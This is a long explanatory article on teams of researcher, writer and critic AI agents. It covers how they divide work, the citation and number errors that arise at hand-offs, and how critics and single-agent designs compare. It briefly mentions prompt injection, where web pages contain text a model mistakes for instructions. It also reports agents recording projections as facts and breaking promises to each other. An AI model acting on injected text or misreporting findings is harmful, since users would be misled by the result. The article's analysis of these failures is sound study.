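# Teams of AI researcher, writer and critic agents: what the division of labour gains, what critics catch, and what must not be trusted between agents

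## How a team of researcher, writer and critic agents works

A multi-agent writing system produces a report or paper by dividing the work among several AI agents. Some search for sources and take notes, one or more turn the notes into a draft, and others look for faults in the draft. The best-known examples are the "deep research" products that search the web and return a long report with citations. Research groups have built similar systems to write literature reviews, fact-checking articles and papers that report experiments.

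### Agents and their roles

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as searching the web or running code, gets the result, and chooses again until it finishes its task. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives almost the same definition. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) adds that a research agent must itself select the next action within at least one stage of the work. Someone who types one prompt after another into a chatbot is therefore not running a research agent.

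At any moment an agent can use only the text in its context window, which holds its instructions, its own earlier steps and whatever its tools have returned. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and sizes differ a lot. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026) tested several models, including Qwen3, with room for 32,768 tokens, which a few long articles would fill, and GPT-4.1-mini, with room for just over a million. Dividing the work eases the limit because one agent can read fifty pages in its own window and pass on half a page, which takes up little room in the other agents' windows.

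The system that Câmara and colleagues built shows the usual division of labour. An orchestrator, the agent that divides and assigns the work, turns the user's question into a list of tasks, each with a search query and a description of what to look for. Several readers then go through batches of documents in parallel and return snippets, each tagged with an identifier computed from its source's web address. An aggregator merges the snippets for each task into a short report and drops duplicates. Together, the readers and aggregator do the job of a researcher, an agent that searches for sources and returns notes on them. The orchestrator then checks what is still missing and either issues new tasks or calls the writer, the agent that turns notes into a draft. Other systems add a critic, an agent that reports faults in the draft but does not write it. A hand-off is anything that one agent passes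 to the next, such as notes, a draft or a verdict.

The researcher and critic may well be the same model in different roles. A role consists of the instructions the agent receives, the tools it can use, the text it may see and the actions it may take. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes helper agents in much the same terms. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) includes a sample definition of a security reviewer, about twenty lines long. The instructions list the weaknesses to look for and tell the agent to say so openly if it finds none. The agent can read and search files but has no tool for editing the code it reviews. It also starts without the conversation that produced the code.

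A model can fail to follow its instructions, but ordinary code can enforce the other three parts of a role. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a critic that must judge a draft without seeing its sources. The program never gives this critic the function that retrieves source documents, so it can't retrieve them regardless of its instructions.

### One claim from web page to finished report

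The following case is invented, including the town and all the figures. A user asks for a report on whether later school starts help teenagers. The town of Merrowby's website has a page on a trial in which two local secondary schools moved the start of lessons from 8:00 to 9:00 in spring 2024. The 212 pupils who kept sleep diaries slept 24 minutes longer on school nights, and their marks did not change.

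The researcher sees its task, a list of search results and the full text of any page it opens. It may open the wrong page or an outdated copy, and a page may contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction (prompt injection). Here the search goes well, and the researcher files this note: "Merrowby 2024, later start: pupils slept 24 min longer, n = 212 [M1]." The note is correct but omits the two schools, the diaries, the restriction to school nights and the marks.

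In this system, the writer sees the question, an outline and the notes of several researchers, but not the pages the notes are based on. One of the other notes concerns a different trial, in which pupils slept 42 minutes longer. The writer produces this sentence: "Later school starts give teenagers 42 minutes more sleep and better marks [M1]." The number comes from the other trial. The claim about better marks is not in any note and perhaps comes from the model's training data. The sentence also extends the finding from the pupils of two schools to teenagers in general. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare such chains to a game of telephone, because content often gets compressed as it passes from one agent to the next, which can distort both the facts and the citations.

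The errors a critic can find depend on what it sees. If it sees only the draft, it can object that a sweeping claim rests on one citation, or that "better marks" comes without a figure, but it can't tell that 42 should be 24. If it also sees the note, it can correct the number and ask where the claim about marks comes from. It needs the page itself to discover that the marks stayed the same. The critic can also raise a false alarm, for instance by objecting to the correct figure because other studies found larger ones.

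Suppose the critic had the note but not the page. The writer now has its draft and the critic's list, and it revises: "In a 2024 trial in Merrowby, 212 pupils slept 24 minutes longer after lessons began later [M1]." The new sentence is accurate, but it doesn't tell a reader who wants to know whether later starts help that the pupils' marks did not change. That fact was lost at the first hand-off, and no later agent had the page to restore it. In a worse run, the writer might have ignored the valid objection, or acted on a mistaken one and spoiled a correct sentence.

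### Kinds of error

The Merrowby sentence contains most of the errors that matter in these systems, and a small change supplies the one it lacks.

| Error | Definition | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A claim, quotation or source with nothing behind it | The better marks, which appear in no note |
| Misquotation | Words or findings attributed to a source that has them differently | "Much longer" in quotation marks, when the page has no such words |
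| Missing or wrong citation | A claim without the source it needs, or with one that does not support it | The 42 minutes, with a citation to the Merrowby page |
| Wrong number | A value that differs from the source, or a real value attached to the wrong thing | 42 instead of 24 |
| Overreach | A claim stated more widely or strongly than its evidence allows | "Teenagers" for the pupils of two schools |
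| Omission | Silence about something the reader needs in order to judge | The unchanged marks |

Fabrication is the most notorious citation error. Sahnan, Corney and colleagues (2025) interviewed four professional fact-checkers for *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?*, and two complained that models cite web addresses that do not exist. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, cite a count of nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Invented references are easier to catch than other citation errors in one respect, because software can look up whether a work exists.

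Misrepresentation of a real source is harder to detect. Liu and colleagues sort such errors into nine categories, one of which is a catch-all. A checker can spot four of them without much grasp of the subject: an altered number, a reversed finding, a swapped name or detail, and a standard term garbled into nonsense. Another four require an understanding of the evidence. The citing sentence may be too broad (a finding about Twitter becomes one about all social media) or too narrow, or the source may support only part of it or none of it. People make these mistakes too. A review of the medical literature cited by Liu and colleagues put the total rate of quotation errors at 25.4%.

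Errors in the same category can do different amounts of damage. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested AI critics by planting errors at three levels of severity. The planted citation errors ranged from a slightly changed quoted value to a reversed conclusion.

When an agent reports a wrong number, it has often copied a real number from the wrong place. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked 256 numerical claims by hand in papers that AI agents had written. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's own files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run, like the 42 minutes above. *Nomad* (2026) gives an example of the same error in business research, where a sentence says revenue grew 15% but the source it cites says the number of users grew 15%.

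Hirsch and colleagues distinguish several kinds of citation failure. They class a sentence that the agent's input does not support as hallucination. A sentence that is faithful to the input can still lack proper citations because the input had no source, the agent dropped the citation, or the agent kept only some of the citations the sentence needs. The usual overall measure is citation recall, the share of claims needing a source that are supported by the sources they cite.

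Overreach is harder to identify, since the sentence usually resembles a fair summary. *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), which describes a system of 30 agents that writes papers from research data, gives the example of a claim about "linear classifiers" when the study had tested only logistic regression, one type of linear classifier. Omission leaves no text to check. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the seven that no AI reviewer caught were all deletions.

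### False and unsupported

Checking a draft against its sources tests only whether they support its claims, not whether the claims are true. If the report gives the correct 24 minutes but cites the other trial, the claim is true but the cited source doesn't support it. If a clerk in Merrowby had typed 24 instead of 14, the source would support the claim, but the report would be wrong even if every agent did its job perfectly.

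Scores often don't distinguish between claims that a source contradicts and claims that couldn't be verified. The grading instructions in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), for example, give a claim zero if the source contradicts it, doesn't contain it, or leaves it unverifiable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that human annotators could trace many of the numbers that a cautious automatic checker could not certify to a proper source, 57% in one sample and 72% in another. An "unverified" label is therefore a reason to check again, but only weak evidence of error.

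A model may also answer from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree. Comparing the text with the source will not reveal this. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls such a citation correct but unfaithful, because the document played no part in producing the answer.

### Three arrangements

In a fixed sequence, each agent finishes before the next begins. In an example from Anthropic's guide to subagents, one agent designs an interface and writes the design to a file, a second implements it from that file, and a third writes the tests. The agents hand off work through files, which anyone can open afterwards to see where a mistake came in. But if later agents can't send work back, an error in the first file carries through to the end.

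An orchestrator with parallel workers suits searches that branch. Câmara and colleagues' system and Anthropic's research system both use this design. The workers usually do not see one another's context windows, so two of them may run the same search or reach different answers to the same question, and the orchestrator has to detect this.

In a shared workspace, the agents read from and write to a common store. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes a wiki that people and agents write together, where each contribution names the person and the agent behind it. Its case studies also show the typical danger of a shared store. Agents recorded projections as if they were measured facts, and later readers could not tell the two apart.

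Many systems mix the three. *LiRA* (Go, Ly and colleagues, 2026), a design for writing literature reviews, starts as a sequence with an outline, then has several writers draft the subsections in parallel before an editor combines them. All the agents post their output to shared message pools, and a reviewer can send a piece back up to three times. ScientistCrew starts each stage as soon as the stages it depends on have finished, so some agents read the literature while others analyse the results.

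### Three kinds of critic

Some critics read only the draft. Waites deliberately withholds the sources from one critic, arguing that an evaluator who knows the evidence exists may accept a claim that the draft never properly argues. The editor agent of Sahnan and colleagues also works from the draft. It asks the writer up to ten questions about unclear passages, then lists edits. Critics of this kind can find contradictions and gaps in the argument, but they can't check a plausible number against its source.

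A critic that reads the draft and its sources can compare the two, but only for the parts of the sources it receives. The citation auditor in ScientistCrew checks each citing sentence against the abstract of the cited paper and notes on it. Skepthical, the reviewing system of Zubeldia and colleagues, retrieves the cited papers themselves, which matters when the support for a claim is in a table rather than the abstract. The reviewer in *CoWriter* (2026) falls between the types. It receives the document and the writing goal but not the chat that led to them, and it can fetch source material to verify something.

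Other critics run code. Skepthical uses Python to test whether a paper's numbers are consistent with one another, and computer algebra to check the mathematics. A model still chooses what to test, whereas a deterministic check uses only ordinary code and no model judgement. ScientistCrew uses deterministic checks for its numbers, recomputing each from the raw results whenever a writer edits the text. In the sleep diary example, code could recompute the 24 minutes but could not determine whether "teenagers" is too broad a word.

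### Earlier frameworks and the present dispute

Much of the vocabulary for agent roles comes from frameworks released in 2023. Waites describes two of them: AutoGen, which let agents talk to one another and combined them with human input and tools, and MetaGPT, which gave its agents job titles from a software company, such as product manager and engineer. STORM, from 2024, wrote Wikipedia-style articles by simulating conversations from several perspectives and grounding the claims in retrieved sources, according to *ViDR* (2026). These systems are now outdated. Some of their parts are still used, such as the message pools that LiRA took from MetaGPT, but results from the models of those years are a poor guide to agents at the end of 2026.

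Designers now hold three main views. Anthropic favours teams of specialists, which can search in parallel and read more than fits in one context window. Yan (2025), writing for the coding-agent company Cognition in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents*, argues that agents must share context because every action carries implicit decisions. This reasoning favours a single agent, or at least a single writer. Waites, and Nguyen and Bagci, seek reliability by separating what agents can access and checking each hand-off. Cognition and Waites have given nearly opposite advice on access. A later Cognition post lists, among the company's past recommendations, that agents should see the same sources, while Waites deliberately withholds sources from a critic. Designers disagree about whether extra agents are worth using, where errors enter, whether critics find them and whether a second agent amounts to a second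 check. They also disagree about whether drafts improve after criticism and what should guard the boundaries between agents.

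## The case for a team of specialists

Nobody can list the steps of an open-ended search in advance, because each result changes what is worth looking for next. A single agent has to follow its leads one after another, and everything it reads accumulates in its context window. In its June 2025 account of Claude's Research feature, Anthropic describes search as compression, which means reducing a large body of text to a few findings, and says several agents can each compress a different part of the text. Willison (2025), a software developer, had seen little reason to run many prompts in parallel when one careful prompt usually gave something useful, but he declared himself "sold" after reading the account.

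### Anthropic's research system, step by step

A user's question goes to a lead agent, which orchestrates the system. The lead agent plans an approach and saves the plan to a memory outside the context window. The system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens, and the plan could otherwise be lost with it.

Next, the lead agent starts several subagents, typically three to five at a time, and assigns each a different aspect of the question. Each subagent works in its own context window. It runs a search, judges the results, and writes its next query to find what is still missing. When it finishes, it returns condensed findings.

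The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether they are enough. If not, it changes its strategy or starts more subagents, and the cycle repeats. Once it has enough, a citation agent reads the report and the source documents to work out where the citations belong. Because this agent adds citations after the text is written, it could cite a source that supports a claim but isn't where the claim came from.

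Anthropic's example of a task that suits a team is finding all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The team split the job among subagents and found the answers, while a single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

In the 2025 version, the lead agent waited for a whole batch of subagents to finish, so it couldn't redirect one that had gone astray, and one slow search could hold up everything.

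### What division is supposed to gain

Anthropic claims three gains for this design: parallel search, more total reading than one context window holds, and separation of concerns.

*Building multi-agent systems* (2026), Anthropic's guide for developers, says the main benefit of parallel search is thoroughness. It says teams often take longer overall than a single agent because they do so much more computation. Anthropic has also reported that running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries, but that comparison was with its own early agents, which searched sequentially.

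A team of agents can read more text than fits in one agent's context window. Five subagents with windows of 200,000 tokens each could read up to a million tokens between them and return a few thousand. Giving a single agent a longer window would only partly solve the problem, because a model's answers can get worse as irrelevant text accumulates. The guide describes a customer-support agent that looks up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens, of which the diagnosis needs perhaps 50 to 100. If a separate agent looks up the order and returns only those tokens, the support agent can keep its window for the fault.

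Separation of concerns means that each subagent has its own instructions, tools and line of search. In the Merrowby case, an agent that found the sleep figures first might keep searching for sleep and never get to the pupils' marks. A second agent, assigned to marks from the start, would begin without that search history. Dividing the tools among agents also helps, because an agent with 20 or more tools often struggles to pick the right one.

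This separation is a drawback when the facts needed for one judgement end up in different context windows. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire, and then voted. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, while individual agents held the facts that favoured the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups running other Claude models did so in only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. An orchestrator avoids the vote because it reads all the subagents' reports, but it still depends on each subagent to report the fact that turns out to matter.

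### What a good assignment contains

The lead agent's instructions determine whether the subagents do different work. Anthropic found that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. In a good assignment on later school starts, the lead agent might ask for trials that measured pupils' marks, with each trial's web address and number of schools and pupils. It would also tell the subagent to prefer education journals and official reports to news stories, and to leave research on sleep to another subagent.

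Anthropic's early lead agents gave short instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025 because nobody had divided the subject by period.

Lead agents also misjudged how much effort a question needed, and some started 50 subagents for a simple query. Anthropic added rules to the prompt in response. A simple fact gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison gets two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may get more than ten subagents. Anthropic also added the guidance on sources after human testers noticed that the agents preferred content farms, which tailor their pages to search engines, to lower-ranked academic papers and personal blogs.

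The 2026 guide also recommends dividing work by the context each task needs rather than by the type of work. Separate agents can research market trends in Asia and in Europe because neither needs to know what the other has read. But one agent should plan, build and test a piece of software, since each hand-off loses some of the reasons behind earlier choices. In one Anthropic experiment, planner, implementer, tester and reviewer agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

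This rule fits awkwardly with a team of researcher, writer and critic, because their roles differ by type of work. It supports using several researchers on separate subjects. It also allows for a critic, because a checker can test a finished text against stated criteria without knowing how it was written. Anthropic recommends separate agents for verifying claims and citations. The rule gives much less support to a chain in which one agent takes notes, another outlines and a third writes. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent that receives the findings also assembles the answer.

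Assigning roles to agents may add little by itself. In the August 2026 study, Anthropic had teams of Claude agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game under one of three sets of instructions. Some agents formed their own teams, some filled prescribed roles such as programmer or play tester, and some took orders from an agent acting as chief executive. The instructions made little difference, but all the games were bad, so a modest advantage would have been hard to detect.

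### How large the gain is

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. The team did especially well on broad questions with several independent directions. Anthropic didn't publish the underlying scores, the number of questions or how many tokens each side used. The figure seems to be a relative gain, in which case it would fit a rise from 30 to 57 points or one from 50 to 95.

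Anthropic found that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. The 2026 guide gives a range of 3 to 10 times as many for equivalent tasks. The extra tokens are used to give each agent its own context, exchange messages and summarise results for hand-offs.

Anthropic also analysed what separates good from bad results on BrowseComp, a test in which agents must find hard-to-locate information on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. Anthropic took this as support for its design, because spreading the work over several context windows lets a system use more tokens.

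But the finding is about how many resources a system uses, and a system can use more without dividing the work. Suppose one agent reads 20 pages and answers half the questions, while a team of five reads 100 pages and answers three quarters. The team may have done better because it divided the search or because it read five times as much. Finding out which requires giving both the same resources, so that the single agent also reads 100 pages.

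Anthropic's best reply is that a single agent's context window fills up, so beyond some point a system can use more tokens only by dividing the work among agents. This reply was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because agents can increasingly condense their earlier context and continue working. Anthropic acknowledges in the 2026 guide that this lets one agent work for much longer.

### Results from 2026

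Teams still outscore single agents on BrowseComp, though newer models have left less room for improvement. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports 83.73% for the best single agent and 86.57% for a team. A Hacker News commenter lists the Mythos 5 results from Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as 88.0% for a single agent and 93.3% for a team. The team therefore missed 17% fewer questions than the single agent with Opus 4.6, and 44% fewer with Mythos 5. The Mythos 5 team also had asynchronous subagents, which can remove the 2025 bottleneck. According to the newsletter Natural20, teams offered a better trade-off between score and time than single agents. It is unclear from the scores alone whether the teams won by dividing the work or by spending more on it.

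Another part of the August 2026 study compared a group of coordinating agents with a group of isolated ones. Anthropic had 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, using a shared forum and reviewing each other's work. The isolated agents each searched an assigned section of code. The coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the isolated agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Roughly half of the 266 flaws were outside the areas assigned to the isolated agents, and within those areas the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. Much of the coordinating group's advantage therefore came from its freedom to choose where to look. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups, which is a good reason to use both methods.

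A mathematical proof is the clearest example of a job too big for one agent. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a team of agents had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the proof-checking program Lean then verified. The work took a little under two weeks and about six billion output tokens, 30,000 times the 2025 research system's context limit. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group, reports that early attempts failed. Without a shared map of which statements depended on which, the agents lost track of their progress and duplicated work. In November Anthropic reported that 1,000 agents running an early Claude Fable 5.2 had reproduced a formal proof with general tools and a shared database. Lean can reject a faulty step without relying on another agent's judgement, but there is no equivalent check for writing a report.

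Anthropic's advice to developers has become more cautious about using several agents. By January 2026 it had seen teams spend months on elaborate systems, then find that better prompts for a single agent worked equally well. For developers who need several agents, Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with an orchestrator and subagents in most cases, but warns that important details often get lost after several hand-offs. It suggests a shared store for research where one agent's discovery should redirect another's search. In October Anthropic advised that using fewer subagents, and letting the main agent load instructions and tools as it needs them, can improve quality while reducing cost and delay.

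### Teams that write

Most of this evidence is about finding information. The evidence on whether a team also writes better comes from research prototypes, many built on older models. Go and colleagues compared LiRA, their system for writing literature reviews, with two other multi-step systems and with direct prompting, where the model writes the whole review from a single prompt. All four used GPT-4o-mini and worked from the reference lists of 250 published reviews, half in computer science and half from 23 subject areas. The citation score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a citation is irrelevant or invented, or when a necessary one is missing. The writing score is the average of ratings out of 5 for coverage, structure and relevance, given by another model, Prometheus 2.

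| System | Citations, computer science | Citations, 23 subject areas | Writing, computer science | Writing, 23 subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.14 | 0.06 | 3.72 | 3.43 |
| MASS-Survey | 0.13 | 0.33 | 3.83 | 3.39 |
| AutoSurvey | 0.63 | 0.55 | 3.78 | 3.53 |
| LiRA | 0.76 | 0.73 | 4.13 | 3.88 |

LiRA leads in every column and does far better than direct prompting on citations, but the systems differed in more than their division of labour. Direct prompting received only the titles and metadata of the references, while LiRA's writers could draw on abstracts or full texts chosen for each subsection. LiRA also cites works by their full titles, which Go and colleagues credit with keeping the model close to its sources. They also removed invented titles before scoring. Splitting the task into stages was not enough by itself, since MASS-Survey does that too and cited no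 better than direct prompting in computer science.

The reviewer agent's contribution is also unclear. When Go and colleagues ran the reviewer on a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, the scores barely changed. They took this to show that the pipeline works with different models, but it could also mean that the reviewer had little effect.

Sahnan and colleagues built QRAFT, in which a planner collects evidence and outlines a fact-checking article, a writer drafts it, and an editor reviews it for up to five rounds. In a test on 1,227 claims, 1.29% of the web addresses QRAFT cited were not in the evidence it had received, compared with 2.30% for a single prompt to GPT-4o-mini. Without the editing stage, the share rose to 3.51%, worse than the single prompt, so separating planning from writing did not produce the improvement.

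Fact-checkers then rated articles on 12 climate claims without knowing the source of each article. On a five-point scale for publishability, they gave the human-written articles 4.83, QRAFT 3.25, the single prompt 3.16 and the older STORM system 2.00. The fact-checkers found that QRAFT presented relevant facts but failed to build them into an argument about the claim. They said a complete QRAFT draft would not save them much time, though it might suggest a structure for their own article.

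## The case for a single agent or a single writer

Agents that only search can work separately without much harm. If two of them find the same page, the system wastes some tokens. Agents that each write part of one product have a harder job, because the parts must fit together. Yan's June 2025 case against teams centres on this difficulty.

### Decisions that nobody states

Yan's example is a request to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. An orchestrator asks one subagent to build the moving background with its pipes and another to build a bird that moves up and down. The first misreads its assignment and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and doesn't move like the original. A final agent then has to combine the mismatched parts.

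Yan thinks that sending both subagents the original request as well would not be enough. In real use, a request often emerges from a long conversation, and the orchestrator may have looked things up before dividing the work. Details from any of this could affect what an assignment means. Yan's first principle is therefore that agents should share context, including the full record of one another's steps.

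Subagents that work at the same time can still clash, even if both now understand the game. They may produce a bird and a background in different visual styles, because the instructions didn't specify a style and neither subagent can see what the other is drawing. Yan's second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

Yan's default is a single agent working in one continuous thread, so that each action can take account of everything before it. If the record outgrows the context window, another model condenses it into the main details, events and decisions. Cognition had trained a small model to do this. Yan admits that condensing is hard to get right and only delays reaching the limit. It also brings back a kind of hand-off, because the condensed record can leave out a decision, as a research note can leave out a fact.

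Yan did not object to subagents like Claude Code's, which at the time usually answered a question and wrote no code, leaving the decisions to the main agent. Anthropic's research system, in which subagents search and a lead agent assembles the answer, largely fits this view.

### Two writers, one report

The same fault can occur in a report. Suppose, in the same invented case, that an orchestrator gives two writers notes on Merrowby and several other trials. One writes about sleep and accepts any trial that measured it before and after the change. The other writes about marks and accepts only trials with a comparison school, which Merrowby lacked. The first writer presents Merrowby as good evidence that pupils sleep longer. The second leaves it out and concludes that nobody has properly studied marks.

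Either standard is defensible, and every citation may be correct, but the report relies on a trial in one section and rejects it in the next without explanation. A critic that compares each sentence with its source would miss this conflict because neither writer stated the standard they used.

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, describes in *Open Deep Research* (2025) how subagents in early versions of its system wrote report sections in parallel. The system was fast, but the reports were "disjoint". The developers kept the parallel researchers but had a single model call write the whole report once the research was finished. Parallel research was still useful because a single agent ran fewer searches on each subject when a question covered several.

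Other developers still divide the writing. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a system in which planning agents first agree on a specification that lists each section's scope and questions. Every section writer receives the whole specification, does its own research and writes in parallel with the others. A global editor then checks the assembled draft for repetition and conflicts, and tells local editors what to change. On three public benchmarks, the system beat the best of the research products from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic by between 0.30 and 5.62 points. It also uses a model trained partly on research tasks, so we can't tell from the scores whether parallel writing helped.

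*SearchArt* (2026) describes another system with parallel chapter writers, each of which receives only the request, its own part of the outline and the evidence for that part. The writer in *TVIR* (2026) instead writes the sections in order and receives summaries of the earlier ones.

A single writer can contradict itself too. *An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026) reports that when one model wrote a full risk assessment, page eight would contradict page three. Splitting the job among six agents helped, but letting all six read and edit one shared record helped more. The developers observed this while building the system and ran no controlled comparison.

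### One writer with several helpers

Ten months after the first post, Yan (2026) relaxed the rule in *Multi-Agents*. Yan argues that several agents can now usefully contribute to a task, as long as only one of them writes and the others supply searches, criticism or advice. Yan still sees little real use of swarms that write in parallel. *Multi-Agents* also describes three patterns that Cognition has tried in its own products.

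The reviewer is the pattern closest to a critic. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, prepares a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program), and a separate agent, Devin Review, examines it. Devin Review finds an average of two bugs per pull request. Roughly 58% of these bugs are severe, such as logic errors, missed edge cases and security weaknesses. The two agents often go through several rounds before a person sees the code.

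Yan reports that this works best when the reviewer starts without the coder's context. The reviewer then has to work out what the program does from the code alone, and it may question an insecure design that the coder accepted because the user asked for it. The reviewer also benefits from a nearly empty context window, while the coder's is full of old commands and discarded ideas after hours of work. The coder still needs its context afterwards to reject findings that conflict with the user's wishes or fall outside the task.

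This seems to contradict the 2025 advice to share everything. They could both be right if sharing matters most between agents whose work has to fit together. A reviewer that misunderstands the plan does limited damage, because it produces objections and the coder decides what to do with them.

The second pattern, which Yan calls the "smart friend", lets a cheap, fast model query a stronger one. Cognition paired its own SWE-1.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but closed only a small part of the quality gap between them, because the weaker model was bad at detecting when it needed help and at choosing questions. Yan recommends that the weaker model send a copy of its whole context with a broad question, such as what to do next. If the weaker model has not opened an important file, the stronger one should tell it to read the file and query again, rather than guess. The pattern worked better between strong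 models. Cognition has run Claude and GPT models together, with each handling the work it does best, and Yan reports gains on the trickiest problems but gives no figures.

In the third pattern, a manager divides a large job among child agents, follows their progress and combines the results. Cognition's *Devin can now manage Devins* explains that the children run in parallel, each with its own workspace and tests, and that the manager can read the full record of their work. Several agents write at once, so the one-writer rule applies at most within each piece. Yan acknowledges that the pattern needed a lot of repair. Managers with little knowledge of the code gave over-detailed instructions, agents acted as if their children had the same information they did, and children did not pass on discoveries that affected the others.

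All this evidence comes from a company's experience with its own coding products. Yan doesn't say how many pull requests the bug figures cover or how often the reviewer raised false alarms, and gives no results for a reviewer that shared the coder's context. Software also has tests that can show whether a correction worked, but there are no such tests for most sentences in a report.

### Tests with conflicting tasks

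Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), working outside Cognition, have since measured how much damage unstated decisions can do. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, they collected pairs of requests for changes to the same program. In a simplified example, one person wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and another wants the option of descending order. One piece of code can do both, but two agents may each rewrite the same line and spoil the other's work. In other pairs, the requests affect different code, but the agents must agree on an interface, such as the form in which one part passes data to another.

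Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 pairs under various arrangements. The table gives the share in which the final program met both requests.

| Arrangement | Competing changes | Shared interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| One agent that delegates each request to a subagent | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two parallel agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
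| Two parallel agents that can exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two parallel agents with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% |

On competing changes, 58% of the parallel agents' failures were true conflicts, in which each agent's work passed its own tests but no combination of the two passed the joint tests. Letting the agents exchange messages helped little. Agents that also had each other's request did nearly as well as a single agent, but their instructions asked them to solve both problems together, so each could attempt the whole job. On competing changes, they used 2.7 times as many tokens as the single agent. An orchestrator that knew both requests also avoided most of the loss, which favours central planning even where several agents write.

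Sharing more history did not always help. When agents working in turn could see the record of earlier edits, they overwrote each other's work in 30% of hand-offs, up from 15% without it. They often mistook their predecessor's edits for failed attempts at their own task. The record listed the edits but not the reasons for them, so it was less complete than the full trace Yan recommends.

Mediratta and colleagues kept only pairs that clash or depend on each other, so the 16% does not estimate how often ordinary teamwork fails. Their result agrees with earlier work on weaker models. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only about 25% of joint tasks, roughly half the success rate of one agent doing both parts. The agents could send each other messages, but these were often vague or late, and some agents broke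 their promises.

Settling disputed points in advance can prevent such conflicts. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, had one agent change an invoice amount from dollars to cents while another wrote code to add up invoices. Without a plan, the second agent always used the old unit, and the combined program failed. When a planner told the second agent about the change beforehand and set the order of work, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in all 15 runs and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in three of five. A report's orchestrator could likewise fix the definitions and the standard of evidence before any section writer starts.

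### What a note can hold

Yan argues from experience. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, add a mathematical argument based on the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Let X be something we want to know, Y a text that bears on it, and Z anything computed only from Y. Then Z cannot hold more information about X than Y does:

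I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

In the Merrowby case, X could be the effect on pupils' marks, Y the town's web page and Z the researcher's note. Suppose a rise, a fall and no change are equally likely before anyone reads the page. The page shows which one occurred, so it provides log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information. The note mentions only sleep, so it provides 0 bits if longer sleep doesn't help predict the effect on marks. A better note could have kept all 1.58 bits, but no note made from the page alone could provide more.

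Tran and Kiela argue that the lowest error rate a writer could achieve with the page is no higher than with only the note, because a writer with the page can produce the same note itself and continue from there.

The argument concerns the best possible use of a text, and a real model may do much worse. A single agent with fifty pages in its window may overlook the line about marks, while a researcher agent that reads only one page may notice it and write it down. Tran and Kiela allow for this. If the single agent in effect works from a degraded version of the page, the inequality no longer determines whether that version or a note made from the intact page holds more information.

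A note can also be easier to use than its source. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) gave one agent a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries and another the number of the entry it needed. Qwen3.5-27B answered 22 of 25 cases correctly when given the whole table in a compact code. It answered all 25 correctly when the agent with the table first learnt which entry mattered and sent only that one. With eight times as much room to reason, the model also answered all 25 correctly from the full table, so the earlier errors were not due to missing information.

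The inequality also applies only if the single agent has the text that the note came from. Five researchers may open pages that a single agent would never reach, and the inequality doesn't cover notes on those pages. It therefore doesn't weaken the main argument for parallel search.

### The experiment with equal budgets

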